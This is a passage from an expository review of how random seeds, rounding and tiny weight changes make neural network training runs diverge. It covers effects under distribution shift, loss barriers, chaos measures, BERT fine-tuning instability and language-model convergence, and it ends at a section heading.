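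Some training recipes are less stable across random seeds. Jordan doubled the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, from its best value. The test-set standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the underlying variance grew fivefold. Instability was greater in the larger version of BERT, a 2018 language model that developers fine-tune, or train further, on particular tasks. On a task with 3,668 training examples, 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version had an underlying standard deviation of 0.21 points, compared with 2.08 points for the larger version. Keeping the best of several runs of the larger version would therefore have produced a better model.

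### The same comparison on shifted images

Jordan next trained a standard network, ResNet-18, 1,000 times on ImageNet and applied the formula to five test sets. The networks averaged 71.0% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images.

| Test set | Contents | Underlying standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Held-out photographs | 0.034 points |
| ImageNetV2 | Re-collected photographs | 0.071 points |
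| ObjectNet | Objects in varied settings | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 0.257 points |

The runs have nearly the same accuracy in-distribution, but their accuracies differ more the further the test images are from ordinary photographs. The differences on sketches are real but modest. If accuracies are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gap between two runs is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, which is 0.29 points here. Among 50 runs, at least one pair would probably differ by more than a point.

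These figures suggest that the seed alone is unlikely to explain a gap of one or two points between two published models on ImageNetV2, at least if their training recipes are as stable as the one Jordan tested. Jordan measured a total spread between runs of 0.118 points on the ordinary ImageNet test set. ImageNetV2 has a fifth as many images, so the spread there should be about √5 times as large. Two runs would then typically differ by about 0.3 points, mostly because the test set is small.

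D'Amour and colleagues found a much larger spread in accuracy on corrupted images. They trained ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same kind, 50 times. On ordinary ImageNet images, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On the most strongly pixelated images in ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test set with artificial corruptions, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

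Two runs therefore typically differ by 1.13 × 2.4, or 2.7 points, on pixelated images. The best and worst of 50 would usually be about 11 points apart. Sampling noise can't explain this. The test set has 50,000 images, and if errors are independent between images, the spread between runs is largest when every image is equally hard. Even then it is only

√(0.197 × 0.803 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0018,

or 0.18 points, for a typical gap of 0.2 points. The observed gap is more than ten times as large.

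Pixelation, however, is the most extreme of the published cases. The standard deviation was 0.8 points for reduced contrast, 0.7 for motion blur and 0.3 for changed brightness. On ObjectNet, whose photographs are unaltered, it was 0.2 points, close to Jordan's 0.18 for a smaller network. The network recognises fewer than one in five of the pixelated pictures, so it is nearly useless on them whichever seed its developer chose. A person may also have trouble with some pictures this pixelated, so it is doubtful whether the change counts as a small shift.

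Accuracy also varied between runs of a larger model. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned BiT, which had already been trained on 300 million images, 30 times from the same starting weights. On pixelated images, BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50, at 55.5%, and its standard deviation was lower, at 0.8 points. But on low-contrast images its standard deviation was 1.9 points, more than twice that of ResNet-50, and on ObjectNet it was 0.5 points.

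Because the spread on ObjectNet is small, D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to check that it was real. The test keeps the errors but reassigns them at random among the models, measures how much the models' scores then differ, and repeats this many times. If the actual scores nearly always differ more than the shuffled ones, some models are better than others. The spread on ObjectNet was unusually wide (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT), while the spread on ordinary ImageNet images was not (p = 0.20 and 0.47). Jordan's formula compares the same two quantities algebraically and gives the same answer.

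Ordinary accuracy did little to predict which runs would do better on the corrupted images or ObjectNet. On the corrupted images, none of its correlations were statistically distinguishable from zero. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50, which could also be due to chance, and 0.47 for BiT, which probably isn't.

### Cameras, skin types and hospital routines

The retinal experiment is the closest to a hospital's situation. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs from the United States and India, leaving one type of camera out of the training data. The AUC varied more between runs on the unseen camera than on the ordinary test. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007) even after accounting for the smaller number of photographs from the unseen camera (287, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test).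 With so few photographs, the size of the extra variation is much less certain than its existence.

The calibration of two runs was also nearly identical on all four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth. A medical model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the disease. If a clinic refers every patient above a fixed predicted risk to a specialist, the number of referrals could therefore depend on the seed.

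The evidence on skin conditions is weaker. Ten runs of a classifier had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy seemed to vary more within some skin types. To check whether small group sizes explained this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images and measured the spread within the resulting random groups. Of the four skin types tested, only type IV, with 798 images, varied more than chance would suggest (p = 0.03). If variation were unrelated to skin type, four independent tests would still have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value that low. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

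Another experiment used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. Doctors usually order the relevant blood test in the morning, but may repeat it at other times for patients they are worried about. The timing of a test is therefore related to the patient's risk, but this relationship depends on the hospital's routine and may be different elsewhere.

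D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, with five seeds for each of three architectures. On ordinary test data, the models scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that rewards finding cases without too many false alarms. For the stress test, they shifted all the patient records to another time of day and removed blood tests that were not needed for the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between models. Of two models that differed only in their seed, one was far more sensitive to the changes, and the decisions that flipped in each model were mostly about different patients.

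A preliminary experiment suggests that this failure, unlike the surgical ink one, was not structural, meaning that a model could be accurate without using timing. A model trained without the time stamps matched the others on the ordinary test, so the developers could have removed this source of failure with no apparent loss of performance.

### Gender stereotypes in BERT

Stress tests can also measure properties other than accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times with different seeds, producing 100 models for each task. In one task, the models score how similar two sentences are. The researchers had each model compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and used the difference between the two scores as the model's gender association for doctors. They did the same for other professions and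 correlated the results with the share of women in each profession in the United States.

A model that ignores gender would show no correlation with employment statistics. Among the 100 models, this correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, while their scores on the task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. In a second task, deciding which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research on several types of system had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of system.

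The range across 100 models is wider than the gap between a typical pair. But accuracy and stereotyping were only weakly related (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08), so a developer could choose a less stereotyped model without giving up much accuracy. In the pronoun task, models fine-tuned from the same copy of BERT tended to resemble each other, so part of the difference existed before fine-tuning.

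The ordinary score is sometimes informative. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned the five copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies' ordinary accuracy varied by no more than about one point and was a poor guide to performance on most of the stress tests for this task. For sentences with spelling mistakes, however, performance had a rank correlation of 0.40 or slightly higher with ordinary accuracy. Spelling mistakes presumably occur in ordinary text too, so the ordinary test may partly cover them.

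### A spread that no seed would reveal

Some training procedures don't use a random seed but still leave important behaviour undetermined. A genetic risk score is a weighted sum of a person's genetic variants, many of which are usually inherited together. Suppose variant X raises eye pressure and variant Z has no effect, but people in one population nearly always inherit both or neither. A score based on Z will work about as well as one based on X in that population, but worse in a population where the two variants are less closely linked.

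Researchers usually sort correlated genetic variants into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues used UK Biobank data to build 1,000 genetic scores for eye pressure, each from a different selection of variants. The scores did about equally well on British participants who were not in the training data. Their performance varied much more on participants whom the study classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

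The standard rule for choosing representatives did slightly better than random choices on the British participants and no better on the others. Anyone who applied it would get the same score every time and see no sign of a problem. Retraining with new seeds can also fail to reveal a problem.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) try to find models that retraining with a different seed would miss. They define the degree of underspecification as the volume of the largest set of models that all have low error on the training and validation data but disagree on shifted data, divided by the volume of the whole space of possible models. Nobody can calculate this ratio for a real network, so Teney et al. train several models together and penalise them for relying on the same features.

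The penalty works through each model's input gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two models for the same example, the penalty is

cos²(g₁, g₂),

which is 1 when both models respond to the same changes and 0 when the gradients are at right angles. On its own, this would also reward models that differ only in their response to meaningless pixel patterns. A second penalty therefore keeps the gradients close to the kinds of variation found in natural images.

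Teney and colleagues used penalties to make three models differ from one another in how they answered questions about pictures. The models gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the image. Teney and colleagues say they needed the penalties because different starting weights don't always produce significantly different models. However, the penalties may produce a model that ordinary training never would. Retraining with a different seed is therefore more informative for someone who wants to know how much the next run of an existing training procedure will differ from the last.

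### Two benchmarks with less sign of a problem

D'Amour and colleagues concluded that underspecification is "ubiquitous" in modern machine learning. On the WILDS benchmark, however, Koh and colleagues judged the variation between trained models to be comparable under shift and in-distribution. They trained at least three models per dataset and, after excluding two datasets, report average standard deviations of 2.6 points under shift and 2.0 points in-distribution. Their published figures for the remaining eight datasets average about 2.2 and 2.1 (if one dataset's correlation score counts as a percentage), so the gap may be even smaller.

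They suggest that the design of WILDS may be the reason. Its training data come from several hospitals, cameras or regions, and developers can choose their settings using validation data from different ones. Both provide information about shifts that an ordinary training recipe lacks. If this explanation is right, the WILDS results show how to reduce underspecification but are weaker evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

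Results also differ widely between the datasets behind these averages. For tumour images, the standard deviation across runs was 6.4 points at the new hospital and 5.2 in-distribution. D'Amour and colleagues' design requires runs with nearly equal in-distribution scores, and these were far from equal. The training recipe is unstable, and a hospital would still typically see a gap of about 7 points between two runs.

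One of the excluded datasets, a set of online comments, looks more like D'Amour and colleagues' examples. Accuracy was 92.2% on all comments, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 56.0% on the worst group, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Koh and colleagues left the dataset out because scores on a small group vary more. But independent errors could produce a spread of 3.6 points only if the group had about 190 comments or fewer, since √(0.56 × 0.44/190) is 0.036. In a much larger group, most of that spread would reflect real differences between runs.

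Three runs are also very few for measuring a spread. With normally distributed scores, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half to six times the estimate. Averaging over eight datasets helps, but WILDS could easily have missed a doubling of the spread on any one of them.

Tabular data, such as survey answers and medical records in columns, provide less direct evidence. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 types of model on 15 tasks, including predicting hospital readmission and loan repayment. In-distribution accuracy and the change in how common each outcome was together explained more than 99% of the variance in accuracy on the shifted data.

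Gardner and colleagues' main comparison uses one tuned model per method and task, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, but it does limit how large that effect could have been. If shifted accuracy had a standard deviation of, say, 10 points over all tasks and models, an unexplained 0.7% of the variance would correspond to √0.007 × 10, or about 0.8 points. That would include the effects of seeds, architectures and everything else. The tasks have far fewer input features than an image has pixels, so the result may not apply to deep networks for images or text.

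### How a straight line can hide the spread

Across many architectures, in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy on re-collected images almost perfectly. But in Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet runs of one recipe, in-distribution accuracy explained less than 1% of the variance in accuracy on any of the shifted test sets. These results are compatible because accuracy varies much more across architectures than between runs of one recipe.

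Suppose shifted accuracy equals in-distribution accuracy minus a constant, plus a random deviation that varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. Among models whose in-distribution accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the deviations make up 0.25²/(10² + 0.25²), or 0.06%, of the variance in shifted accuracy, so the points appear to lie on a perfect line. Among runs of one recipe, whose true in-distribution accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.034 points, the same line explains 0.034²/(0.034² + 0.25²), or about 2%, of the variance. Sampling noise in the measured scores reduces this further. An R² below 0.01 between runs is therefore expected even if the line holds.

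For pixelated images, a random deviation of 2.4 points would still allow an R² of about 0.95 among models that vary by 10 points. A developer can rely on a line that fits this well to choose between a weak architecture and a strong one, but not between two runs of the strong one.

### When the seed matters

The experiments disagree mainly about how much runs differ, and several conditions seem to affect the amount. One is whether the new data contain features that the training data lack. Jordan connects this with a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who analysed a simple classifier. Training data don't constrain the weights on features that never appear in them, so those weights depend on their starting values. This doesn't affect predictions until the new data contain these features. The theory would explain why runs differ more on sketches than on re-collected photographs, but not why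 pixelation has three times the effect of reduced contrast on the same network.

Models trained with different seeds can have the same average score but differ on particular kinds of example, as with the online comments. The pronoun models also had nearly the same accuracy but differed in their use of stereotypes. The amount of training data may also affect how much results vary. The larger version of BERT was unstable when it had only a few thousand examples to learn from.

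The word "ubiquitous" is defensible if it means that some behaviour of almost any large network depends on the seed, but the evidence doesn't show that most small shifts cause large differences between runs. On re-collected photographs, the effect was less than a tenth of a point. All of these networks date from 2023 or earlier and are small by current standards, so their figures are not estimates for newer systems.

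A developer can exploit the spread by training several models and keeping the one that does best on a stress test. The best of 50 runs is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 5.4 points on pixelated images and 0.6 on sketches. But D'Amour and colleagues found that a run's accuracy on one corruption did little to predict its accuracy on another. Jordan found a noticeable relation only between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many drawings, and even there the R² was 0.14. A run chosen because it does well on pixelated images may be no better than average on foggy ones, so the developer needs to know which shift to expect.

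## Why identical training runs drift apart

Summers and Dinneen found that varying only the starting weights, the data order or the augmentation made versions of their CIFAR-10 classifier disagree at least as much as varying every source of randomness at once. They varied one source at a time, with 100 runs for each. Pairs of models disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% when only the data order varied, and 10.7% when only the augmentation varied. When they fixed every seed and let only the rounding on the graphics processor vary, pairs still disagreed on 10.5%.

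Combining the sources of disagreement produces no more of it than a single source does, so the sources do not each add their own share. Summers and Dinneen concluded that the amount of disagreement depends on the training process, which amplifies any initial difference, whatever its origin.

### Changing one weight in its last digit

They then looked for the smallest difference that would have this effect. They picked one weight in the first layer at random and moved it to the next number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else the same. In one such pair, the two networks reached accuracies of 25.74% and 25.56% after one pass through the data, and 41.27% and 30.85% after three. Both finished at about 90%. Across 100 runs with a change of this kind, pairs of models disagreed on 10.6% of test images, practically the same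 as with different seeds.

The pattern was similar for a small language model (17.7% disagreement after the tiny change, 17.4% with all sources varying) and for a larger network on ImageNet (20.6% and 20.7%). It was weaker on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where the tiny change produced only about half the usual disagreement. The predictions of linear models stayed identical. Adding a single hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) made training unstable.

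Jordan repeated the experiment by multiplying one starting weight by 1.001, and found that this had nearly the same effect as changing the seed when training was long, but a smaller effect when it was short. After 128 passes through the data, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. In short training runs, the altered network disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5%, and networks with different seeds on about 8.5%.

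### How a difference grows

A loss function with only one weight, w, shows how this can happen. Take the loss w⁴/4 − w²/2, which has two valleys, at w = −1 and w = 1, and a ridge between them at w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, each training step replaces w with

w − 0.5(w³ − w).

Suppose one copy starts at 0.000000001 and the other at −0.000000001. Near the ridge w³ is negligible, so each step multiplies w by 1.5. Within 55 steps, one copy is in the valley at 1 and the other is in the valley at −1. If both copies had instead started in the valley at 1 with the same difference between them, the next step would have removed nearly all of it.

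For two copies that are still close together, with a difference of δ between them, one step gives approximately

δ_next = (1 − ηh) · δ,

where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss, positive in a valley and negative on a ridge. The difference grows on any ridge. It also grows in a valley steeper than 2/η, because each step then overshoots the bottom by more than the copy's previous distance from it. The loss surface of a linear model has no ridges, so with a suitable learning rate its copies stay together. A deep network has a different curvature in each of millions of directions, and these curvatures change during training, so the formula can't predict how far two copies will end up apart.

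### Copying a network during training

Summers and Dinneen made their tiny change before training began. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) varied the timing and size of the change. They trained a network for a chosen number of steps, made two copies, and altered the weights of one. Both copies then continued training with the same data order and augmentations, using deterministic arithmetic. Without the change to the weights, the two copies finished identical, so any difference at the end must have come from that change.

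They altered the weights either by adding random noise to all of them or by shifting them in the direction of an extra training step on a randomly chosen batch, a direction training might have taken anyway. They measured each change relative to the random starting weights, so a 1% change is about a hundredth of the overall size of those weights.

At the end of training, the copies were compared with four measures. The simplest was the distance between the two sets of weights. The second was the loss barrier between the networks, and the third was the same barrier after matching up their internal units. The fourth compared the outputs of a late layer on the same 1,000 images, to see whether both networks treated the same images as similar.

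### Loss barriers and renumbered units

To find the loss barrier, one moves in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and records how far the loss rises above the level expected from the two ends. If θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights and L is the loss, the barrier is the largest value of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

for α between 0 and 1. Kwok and colleagues computed it at 11 evenly spaced points. A barrier near zero suggests that both networks lie in the same valley of the loss surface.

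The barrier can be high even when two networks compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of a number. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. With weights 1 and −1, an input of 5 gives 5 + 0 = 5, and an input of −5 gives 0 + 5 = 5. A second network with weights −1 and 1 computes the same function because it has the same two units in the opposite order.

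Halfway between the two networks, both weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every input. On a test with the inputs 1 and −1, the squared error is zero for both networks and 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1. The distance between the two networks' weights is √8, or about 2.8. Swapping the two units of the second network reduces both the distance and the barrier to zero.

Neural networks have permutation symmetry, meaning that reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's output. A layer with 64 units has 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, equivalent orderings, so a large distance between two networks' weights is weak evidence that they behave differently.

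Kwok and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that reorders one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible. This didn't lower the barriers. Although the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best ordering, it had lowered the barriers between networks with different starting weights in earlier work. Its failure here suggests that the copies had learned different functions. The disagreements that Summers and Dinneen counted are more direct evidence, because reordering units can't change a network's predictions.

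### Sensitivity falls early in training

In their main experiment, Kwok and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the start of training, a change of 0.01% produced a large barrier, and so did a change to a single weight. The same changes produced much smaller barriers when applied after 125 steps, when the network had trained on only about a third of the images. Halfway through training, only a change of 10% still produced a barrier.

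The direction of the change hardly mattered at the start of training but mattered later. Larger batches, a wider network with fewer layers, and a longer warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises gradually) each made training more stable. Combining the wider network with the longer warm-up helped more than either alone, but changes at the very start still produced barriers.

In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar transition with a change of size 10⁻⁷. For the VGG-16 network, the change led to a substantial barrier only if they made it within the first 2,500 steps. Even when they made it much earlier, the barrier appeared only after step 2,500. The path of the weights turned in a new direction at about the same step, and they suggest that this turn marks the end of the sensitive phase. For a 20-layer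 network of the type Kwok and colleagues used, the transition came between steps 100 and 500, so the length of the phase depends on the network.

An earlier result seems to contradict this. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes, then let the random choices differ. The spread in final accuracy was nearly as large as when the choices had differed from the start, and it fell only gradually as they introduced the differences later. But they let the randomness continue for the rest of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change and then kept everything the same. Spread in accuracy is also a different measure from a barrier, since two networks can lie in the same valley and still give different answers to some examples. Plausibly, the early phase largely determines which valley a network ends up in, and later randomness determines where in the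 valley it stops.

### Lyapunov exponents and the fastest learning rate

Physicists describe sensitivity to tiny changes with a Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical systems move apart. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, applied this to a network with 83 weights that classified iris flowers. They trained a network alongside several slightly altered copies, and calculated

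Λ = (1/τ) · ln(average distance at step τ / average distance at the start),

where the distance is the sum of the differences between corresponding weights, and τ is the step at which the distance stops growing. If Λ is positive, the copies move apart exponentially. If it is negative, they come together.

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, measured Λ for a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained on MNIST. Each step used all the training images, so there was no randomness from batches. They altered each starting weight by at most 10⁻⁸. At a learning rate of 10, Λ averaged 0.68, so the distance between the original and altered runs nearly doubled at each step on average. The growth lasted about 30 steps, multiplying the distance by roughly e^(0.68 × 30), or 700 million.

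They then tried a range of learning rates from 50 starting points. Λ was positive for none of the starting points at low rates and for nearly all of them at high rates. The network reached 90% test accuracy in the fewest steps at a learning rate of about 7.5, around the rate at which nearly every starting point had become sensitive. At much higher rates, it failed to learn.

*Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, looked at where the copies end up. The team trained 25 altered copies alongside the original at each learning rate and summarised each training path as a single series of numbers. The copies finished close together at learning rates below about 7.5, but their end points spread widely at higher rates. This network therefore learned fastest at a rate where the outcome also started to depend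 on tiny details.

The coincidence doesn't show that sensitivity speeds up learning. Higher learning rates mean larger steps, which can save time whether or not sensitivity helps, and 90% is an easy target on MNIST. The 2025 paper reports similar results for other small networks and for CIFAR-10, but the team left to future work the random batches that developers use to train most networks. Kwok and colleagues did use random batches, with a learning rate of 0.1, and found that neither the distance between copies nor the barrier grew exponentially. There is therefore stronger evidence that training is sensitive than that it is chaotic in the physicist's sense.

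### How hardware supplies the first difference

With a fixed seed, two runs start with the same weights and see the same examples in the same order. But a graphics processor may still add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The resulting difference of 0.003% in one operation is, in relative terms, about 400 times as large as Summers and Dinneen's change to the last digit of a weight, and it can recur at every step.

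Once rounding has altered one weight, sharing a seed no longer keeps the two runs identical, which explains how rounding alone could produce 10.5% disagreement. Jordan also saw about the same disagreement after changing only the numerical precision of the first training step.

### Making a run repeatable

Deterministic software and fixed seeds together make a run repeatable on the same system. Repeatability helps developers find bugs and lets auditors check how a model was made. It also made the copying experiments possible.

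Fixing the seed and using deterministic software doesn't make the outcome of training less arbitrary. Suppose a developer corrects one wrong label among 50,000 training images and retrains with the same seed and software. The correction changes at least one training step slightly, and in the setting that Summers and Dinneen studied, the new model would probably disagree with the old one on about a tenth of test images. Hardly any of those disagreements would be related to the corrected label. To measure the effect of the correction, the developer would need to train several models with it and several without.

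### Making the outcome less arbitrary

Starting from a shared pretrained model usually reduces the differences between runs. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random starting weights, but the benefit depended on the task. An image network was more stable when it was pretrained on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 than when the order was reversed.

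More pretraining didn't always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT taken from three points in its pretraining, and on two of five tasks the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. When they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems, it was also less stable in some cases after longer pretraining. They suspect that a model can become so closely fitted to its pretraining data that small changes disturb it more easily.

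Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model also inherit its arbitrary features. In D'Amour and colleagues' pronoun experiment, BERT models that shared a pretrained model tended to resemble one another, including in their use of stereotypes. Developers who all start from one model may get consistent results that would have been different if its makers had pretrained it with another seed.

Averaging the weights of several models works only if the barriers between them are low. In the two-unit example, the average of two perfect networks returns 0 for every input. Averaging is more likely to work if the models separated after the sensitive phase or came from the same pretrained model. But fine-tuned language models can also have high barriers between them, so a developer should test the averaged model before relying on it. Measuring the distance between the models can't replace this test,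 because Kwok and colleagues found little or no relation between distance and barriers in their fine-tuned language models.

Ensembles avoid the problem by averaging the models' predictions instead of their weights. Summers and Dinneen measured how often two separately trained ensembles disagreed on CIFAR-10. They also tested two methods that need less compute. A snapshot ensemble needs only one training run, in which the learning rate falls to zero several times and the developer saves a model each time. Test-time augmentation averages one model's predictions for several versions of the same image, such as the original and its mirror image.

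| Method | Training runs needed | Disagreement between two repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 10.7% |
| Ensemble of 2 | 2 | 6.9% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 5 | 4.1% |
| Ensemble of 20 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Single model with mirror images | 1 | 8.2% |
| Snapshot ensemble of 5 | 1 | 6.1% |
| Snapshot ensemble with mirrored and cropped images | 1 | 4.6% |

If each model's output combines a part common to all runs with a random part specific to its own run, averaging N models should shrink the random part by a factor of √N. If disagreement shrinks in proportion, it should be 7.6% for two models, 4.8% for five and 2.4% for twenty. The measured figures are slightly lower but follow the same pattern, in which halving the disagreement takes about four times as many models.

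The less compute-intensive methods still require extra computation each time someone uses the model, and they didn't help on every dataset. Snapshot ensembles didn't help on MNIST, and on ImageNet they reduced disagreement from 20.7% to 14.4%, a smaller relative reduction than on CIFAR-10.

Summers and Dinneen measured all of this on ordinary test images, so their figures don't show how much an ensemble would reduce the differences between runs on images from a new type of camera. Averaging should help there too if the runs make different mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake they all make. If every skin-cancer classifier in an ensemble relied on surgical ink, the ensemble would too.

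## How much language models differ between training runs

Most of the experiments on how training runs diverge used small image classifiers that started from random weights. Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text, then fine-tune it for a particular purpose. The random seed can affect the outcome of both stages. Researchers studied fine-tuning first because it took little enough compute to repeat a hundred times.

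### Equal test scores, different grammar

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small output layer. Their accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

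McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that checks whether a model uses grammar. In some pairs, the subject and object are swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but the sentences contain the same words, so a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. The correct answer for these pairs is always no, and the models' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Two typical models would differ by less. A person who can do the MNLI task would find these pairs easy, but the models' MNLI scores gave almost no indication of how they would do on them.

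*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later findings about these 100 models. On sentence pairs that shared many words, some models used grammar, while others treated each sentence as little more than a bag of words. Grouping the models by this behaviour gives nearly the same two groups as grouping them by which valley of the loss surface they lie in. A loss barrier between two of these models therefore corresponds to a difference that a user could notice.

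### Fine-tuning runs that failed outright

Some fine-tuned models did badly even on the ordinary test, especially those trained on few examples. In one set of BERT runs on RTE, a small collection of sentence pairs, 48% of the models scored below 55%, close to guessing. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) traces much of this to a missing correction in the optimiser.

The optimiser, Adam, sets the size of each step using running averages of the recent gradients (which give the direction and steepness of the loss) and of their squares. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and by different proportions. Standard Adam corrects for this by multiplying the learning rate at step t by

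√(1 − β₂^t) / (1 − β₁^t),

where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages forget old values. The version that most people used for BERT left this out. With the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the factor is 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. Without it, the tenth step is about 6.5 times too large and the hundredth more than three times too large.

Fine-tuning on fewer than 10,000 examples typically takes fewer than 1,000 steps, so most of it happens while the steps are oversized. On a large dataset such as MNLI, most of the training happens later, when the steps are close to their intended size. This fits with the uniformly good MNLI scores of McCoy and colleagues' models.

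*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) found that in failed runs the gradients nearly vanished in the lower layers, so those layers almost stopped learning. Restoring Adam's bias correction made fine-tuning more stable, as did training for longer at a lower learning rate.

A developer can recognise such a failure from the ordinary test score and discard the model. The differences in grammar are a separate problem, because all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models trained successfully by that measure.

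### Repeating the pretraining

Repeating pretraining costs far more, so many researchers rely on public collections of repeated pretraining runs. MultiBERTs is one such collection for BERT. PolyPythias contains ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with copies saved throughout training. DataDecide has larger models and also varies the data. It includes three runs of a one-billion-weight model on each of 25 collections of text (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*). Each of these runs covers 100 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

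In Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, the question is whether runs become more alike as they train. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models give to token s, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_s p(s) · ln[p(s)/q(s)].

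This measure is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions differ more. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of PolyPythias runs, using five runs per model size and 4,662 tokens of held-out text.

Earlier studies compared runs by the correlation between their predictions, which can be misleading. Two untrained models both give nearly equal probabilities to every token, but the tiny differences among those probabilities are random, so the correlation between the models' predictions is near zero. KL divergence correctly shows that the predictions are close.

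### Better predictions, less agreement

The runs didn't simply grow more alike as they learned. Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases:

| Phase | Training steps | Change in the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Up to about 16 | All runs give nearly equal probabilities to every token |
| Sharp convergence | About 16 to 256 | The runs learn how common each token is and become more alike |
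| Sharp divergence | About 256 to 2,000 | The runs start to use context, each in its own way |
| Slow reconvergence | From about 2,000 | Larger models slowly become more alike again |

The models' average loss fell throughout, including the phase in which they moved apart. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose two models see two contexts, and at first each gives the correct next word a probability of 0.1 in both. Their average loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30, and their KL divergence is zero (treating all wrong words as one option). The first model then learns the first context and the second model learns the second, so that each gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 in one context and 0.1 in the other. Both now have an average loss of 1.20, but in each context the divergence is

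0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76.

If each model later learns the other context too, the divergence returns to zero.

In PolyPythias, how much the runs reconverged depended on the model's size and on the word being predicted. Larger models reconverged faster, while runs of the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of frequent words and of function words, such as "the" and "of", became similar across runs, while predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives stayed further apart. For rare tokens, the runs ended less alike than they had been before training. One would expect this if the seed matters most where the data contain the fewest examples. Because rare words often carry the content of an answer, such as a name, the average over all tokens may understate how much two models' answers differ.

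The later phases also appeared in MultiBERTs, and the overall pattern was similar when PolyPythias models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. The exact step numbers are less general. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the rising learning rate in early training may have affected the phases.

### Skills that only some runs acquire

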